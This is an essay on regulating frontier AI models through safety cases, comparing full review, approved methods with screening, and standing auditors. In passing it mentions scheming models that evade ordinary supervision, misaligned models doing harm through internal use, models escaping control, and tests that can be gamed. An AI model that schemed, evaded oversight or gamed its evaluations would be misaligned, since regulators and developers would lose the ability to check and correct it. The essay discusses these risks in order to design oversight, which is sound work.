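AI developers have no equivalent of the Standard Review Plan, but engineers in other industries have decades of practice with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice. Aerospace and nuclear engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases concern a finished model and argue that tests found nothing too dangerous. The paper points out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

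One safety case claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and attached evidence without arguing why it was enough. A regulator that accepted such documents could end up with "paper safety", in which the safety case is only a formality for approving a decision.

Developers have made progress since their first attempts. Anthropic originally planned to argue separately that its model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to, and that safeguards would catch it if it did. According to Bowman, none of these arguments was strong enough alone. Anthropic instead described nine ways a catastrophe could begin and defended a few dozen smaller claims about them. The work exposed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that was relevant to two or three of the nine. Even so, Bowman preferred to call the document a "risk report", because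 "safety case" implies more rigour than AI safety has.

Outsiders can find weaknesses in such arguments. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike crash cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, which is enough to show that DeepMind had not established its premise.

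The reviewers learned less from the numbers. Two of them tried to weigh DeepMind's test results using a formal theory of evidence, and found the exercise instructive but its outputs not directly useful. This suggests that a regulator could already question the logic of an AI safety case much as ONR questions a reactor designer's, but would struggle to say how much safety a test result demonstrates.

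The FDA has a similar problem with medical devices built on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA staff consider it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. They suggest assessing it more like a trainee doctor, first with broad tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from real or realistic clinical work. The FDA published these ideas in August as early thinking rather than guidance. The approach could work for a device with a defined medical job, but a general-purpose model has no single job to be assessed on.

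### Three designs for one hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer releases a model every month. Two of the year's 12 are new models, and the other ten are updates of them. Employees use each model for six weeks before its release. The developer has to show that each one is acceptably safe in three respects: misalignment, help with biological or chemical weapons, and runaway automation of AI research. A regulator could organise its work in three ways, and the figures below follow from assumptions explained under each:

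| | Full review of every model | Approved method, with screening of changes | Standing auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | Every planned release | A new model, or an update that fails the screening | Nothing in particular; auditors can ask at any time |
| Full-time reviewers | 12 | About 3 | 6 |
| Errors most likely to get through | Faults in the tests; late changes to a model | Faults in the method; updates the developer screened wrongly | Problems in files nobody had time to read |
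| Average delay per release | 30 days | 5 days | 2½ days |

#### Full review of every model

Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months, spread over six people, reviewing a published argument about one danger. At that rate, reviewing three dangers would take 12 person-months per model, and this developer's 12 models a year would need 12 full-time reviewers. That estimate is probably too low, because the team read no internal files. If each model took 16,500 hours, as the Clinch River permit did, the regulator would need about 112 people for this developer alone.

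The 58-day sequence plus two weeks to write the findings takes 72 days. If the review starts when employees begin using the model, 42 of those days pass before the planned release, so the model comes out 30 days late. Users would still get a new model every month, but each one would be a month older.

The staff would always have two or three models under review. By the time they finished the first, the third would have arrived, and a flaw in the first would probably be in all three. Reviewers who see 12 similar files a year may also start to skim. If the developer kept adjusting a model during the review, the staff could approve a version the developer no longer meant to release, much as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

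#### An approved method, with screening of changes

In this design, the regulator approves the developer's test methods, the results its models must achieve, and who makes the decision. The developer then screens each update and applies for a review only if the update crosses a set threshold. Suppose that reviewing the method takes 24 person-months and the approval lasts two years, an average of 12 person-months a year. Full reviews of the two new models add 24. Spot checks of three of the ten updates, at one person-month each, bring the yearly total to 39 person-months, or the work of a little over three people. Only the two new models are delayed, although they may be the ones users want most.

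Google DeepMind already uses a simple screening rule. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will too. Barrett and colleagues object that the company is deliberately improving some of the abilities that could invalidate its safety case, because they also make the product more useful. Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in ability as models scale up among the limitations of its own argument. A large increase in training should therefore trigger a review regardless of the last test result.

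A regulator would need a separate threshold for each danger, and it should measure changes from the last model it approved. Google says that a special version of Neon for cybersecurity set new highs on several tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, The Free Press Journal reports. A regulator that screened by Artificial Analysis' general index would have taken Neon for a minor update, because it scored only one point more than Carbon, an earlier Gemini 4 model.

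Any flaw in the method would affect all 12 models. The developer could also screen an update wrongly, or design it to avoid a review, as the designers at San Onofre had some reason to do. If the developer wrongly passes one of the ten updates, three random spot checks have only a 30% chance of including it. The FDA has yet to resolve a related problem and, according to Digital Health Insights, has asked the public what should happen when a developer can't fully specify future changes to a generative AI tool in advance.

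#### Standing auditors who can stop a release

Here, six auditors work inside the company all year with much the same access as METR's team at Anthropic. Unlike METR, they can demand an answer within, say, five days and halt a model's release or internal use. They spend half as much time per model as the full-review team. If they halt one release a year for 30 days, the average delay is two and a half days.

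Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of reading that comes with employee-level access. But on-site auditors can hear about a change on the day it happens and notice problems that no safety document mentions.

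Auditors who stay for years may become less willing to criticize the company, and some have business ties to it from the start. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A regulator could avoid these conflicts of interest by choosing the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and rotating them.

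The law would also have to specify whether poor evidence alone is enough to halt a release. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but that the evidence for this was inadequate. An auditor with the power to halt releases could have used that assessment to justify either halting a release or allowing it. The NRC treats missing evidence as enough to deny an application, since it rejected Oklo's without finding that the reactor was unsafe.

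Combining standing auditors with an approved method would take about nine people. The auditors could check the developer's screening as it happened, which would probably catch more than three spot checks a year would.

### Models in use before release

In the full-review design, the developer's employees would use each model for 72 days before the regulator finished reviewing it. That period may be more dangerous than the time after release. In its August report, Anthropic judges that misaligned models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through outside use. This makes sense if employees let models write code for later models or work on security systems. The Hugging Face attack also began inside OpenAI, during a test.

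A regulator could insist on finishing its review before any employee used the model for ordinary work. The delay in the hypothetical case would then be 72 days instead of 30 and would hold up the developer's own research, including safety research. Reviewers would also lose some useful evidence, because companies learn a lot about a model from watching employees use it.

Anthropic already reviews its own models before deploying them internally. A lighter rule could require every large developer to do this, tell the regulator beforehand, and let auditors read the review file. Developers would then need full approval only for release or for especially risky internal work.

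A regulator could also review a period of time instead of each model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. With this approach, it doesn't matter how many models a company releases during that period. But reviewers learn about a dangerous model only after employees have been using it.

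### The case for approval before release

Some people want governments to require developers to get permission before releasing the most capable models. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called for developers to prove to a federal regulator that their models are safe, as drug companies must do with the FDA. According to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, he said that satisfying the FDA can cost a drug company about a billion dollars and that AI needs at least as much scrutiny.

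*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme based on the way the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need a "model deployment card" stating the conditions for legal use and the safety measures required afterwards. The scheme would begin well before release, with estimates of a model's abilities at checkpoints during training, so a regulator could learn early that a model was improving faster than its developer had predicted.

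One argument for requiring approval before release is that money can't make up for a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume it can. For a disaster that kills millions of people, only prevention works. This supports requiring approval for the few models that might plausibly cause such a disaster, but gives little reason to require it for the rest.

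Requiring approval also forces companies to produce evidence. Drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, considers this a powerful lesson from the FDA, and an urgent one for AI because companies are so opaque about how they develop and release it. But the institute also notes that the FDA weighs benefits against harms, and there is no agreed way to measure the benefits of a general-purpose model. The nuclear standard avoids this problem because the NRC decides whether a reactor is adequately safe and leaves the owner to decide whether the electricity is worth having.

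### Objections and replies

Many opponents worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months and that a delay would hold up a vast number of harmless uses. A 30-day delay would take up 7% to 10% of that time, and a 72-day delay 16% to 24%. Some of the delayed uses would be protective, such as finding software flaws before criminals do. A regulator could reduce that loss by giving trusted defenders early access.

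The gap can become large in medical AI. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. A program for reading chest X-rays can look for 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. These figures don't show whether American patients are worse off, because some of the missing devices may work badly and some manufacturers may never have applied to the FDA. But they suggest that a regulator can keep useful products from people for years.

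An analyst quoted by Sky News Arabia says that only the largest companies could afford an FDA-style process. The analyst would rather require developers to buy insurance. Lawmakers can spare start-ups by writing rules that cover only the largest developers, as California does. Insurance works well for ordinary harms, but no insurer could pay for the catastrophes that supporters of approval fear.

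Governments could also abuse the power to approve AI models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an AI regulator to punish companies that politicians dislike. It has some reason to expect this, because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian".

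Yet the government did this without any approval law, and in June it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes another informal arrangement. An executive order that month called for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, and the White House decided to keep the rules secret. De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle but wants published thresholds, fixed time limits and someone accountable for the result. The NRC's procedures come much closer to this, since its staff cite a rule in their questions, most of the questions are public, and an applicant it turns down can demand a hearing.

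Industry could also capture the regulator. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) criticises an earlier plan under which technology executives would have helped design the government's reviews. Hatheway also doubts that there are enough independent experts, since nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into industry and private companies own almost 80% of the world's AI computing power.

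The shortage matters most for full review, which would need 60 reviewers for five developers like the hypothetical one, compared with 30 under standing auditors and about 16 under an approved method. The regulator can make developers run tests on their own computers while its staff watch. Tom's Hardware reports that Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden administrations on AI, want Congress to require third-party audits, which would let the government draw on experts it doesn't employ.

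Safety cases can run to several hundred pages, and AI could do some of the reading. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to check whether a safety case follows the rules for structuring one. A model might well spot a claim with evidence but no argument, like the one about cyberattacks. It would probably be worse at noticing a danger the developer never considered. The regulator should not rely on the developer's own model to do the checking.

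The hardest objection to answer is that the science is unsettled. Cotra thinks that talk of verifying safety cases puts "the cart before the horse", because researchers first need far more evidence about how models might escape control and which safeguards work. If a regulator approved models now, its decisions would depend heavily on the judgement of individual reviewers, and the public might take an approval as proof of safety. A premature standard could also lead developers to train models to pass tests that later prove worthless.

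The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues for voluntary testing with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation because companies and officials learn more as collaborators than as adversaries. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's models has come from voluntary access. But voluntary testers can't require a company to answer their questions, and the company can end the arrangement when the answers become awkward.

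An AI regulator could allow limited release under close monitoring before the science is settled, and list the evidence it wants before wider release. The NRC similarly grants construction permits with some design questions still open. Limited release would produce some of the evidence Cotra wants, but it would be safe only if the developer could still withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded copies.
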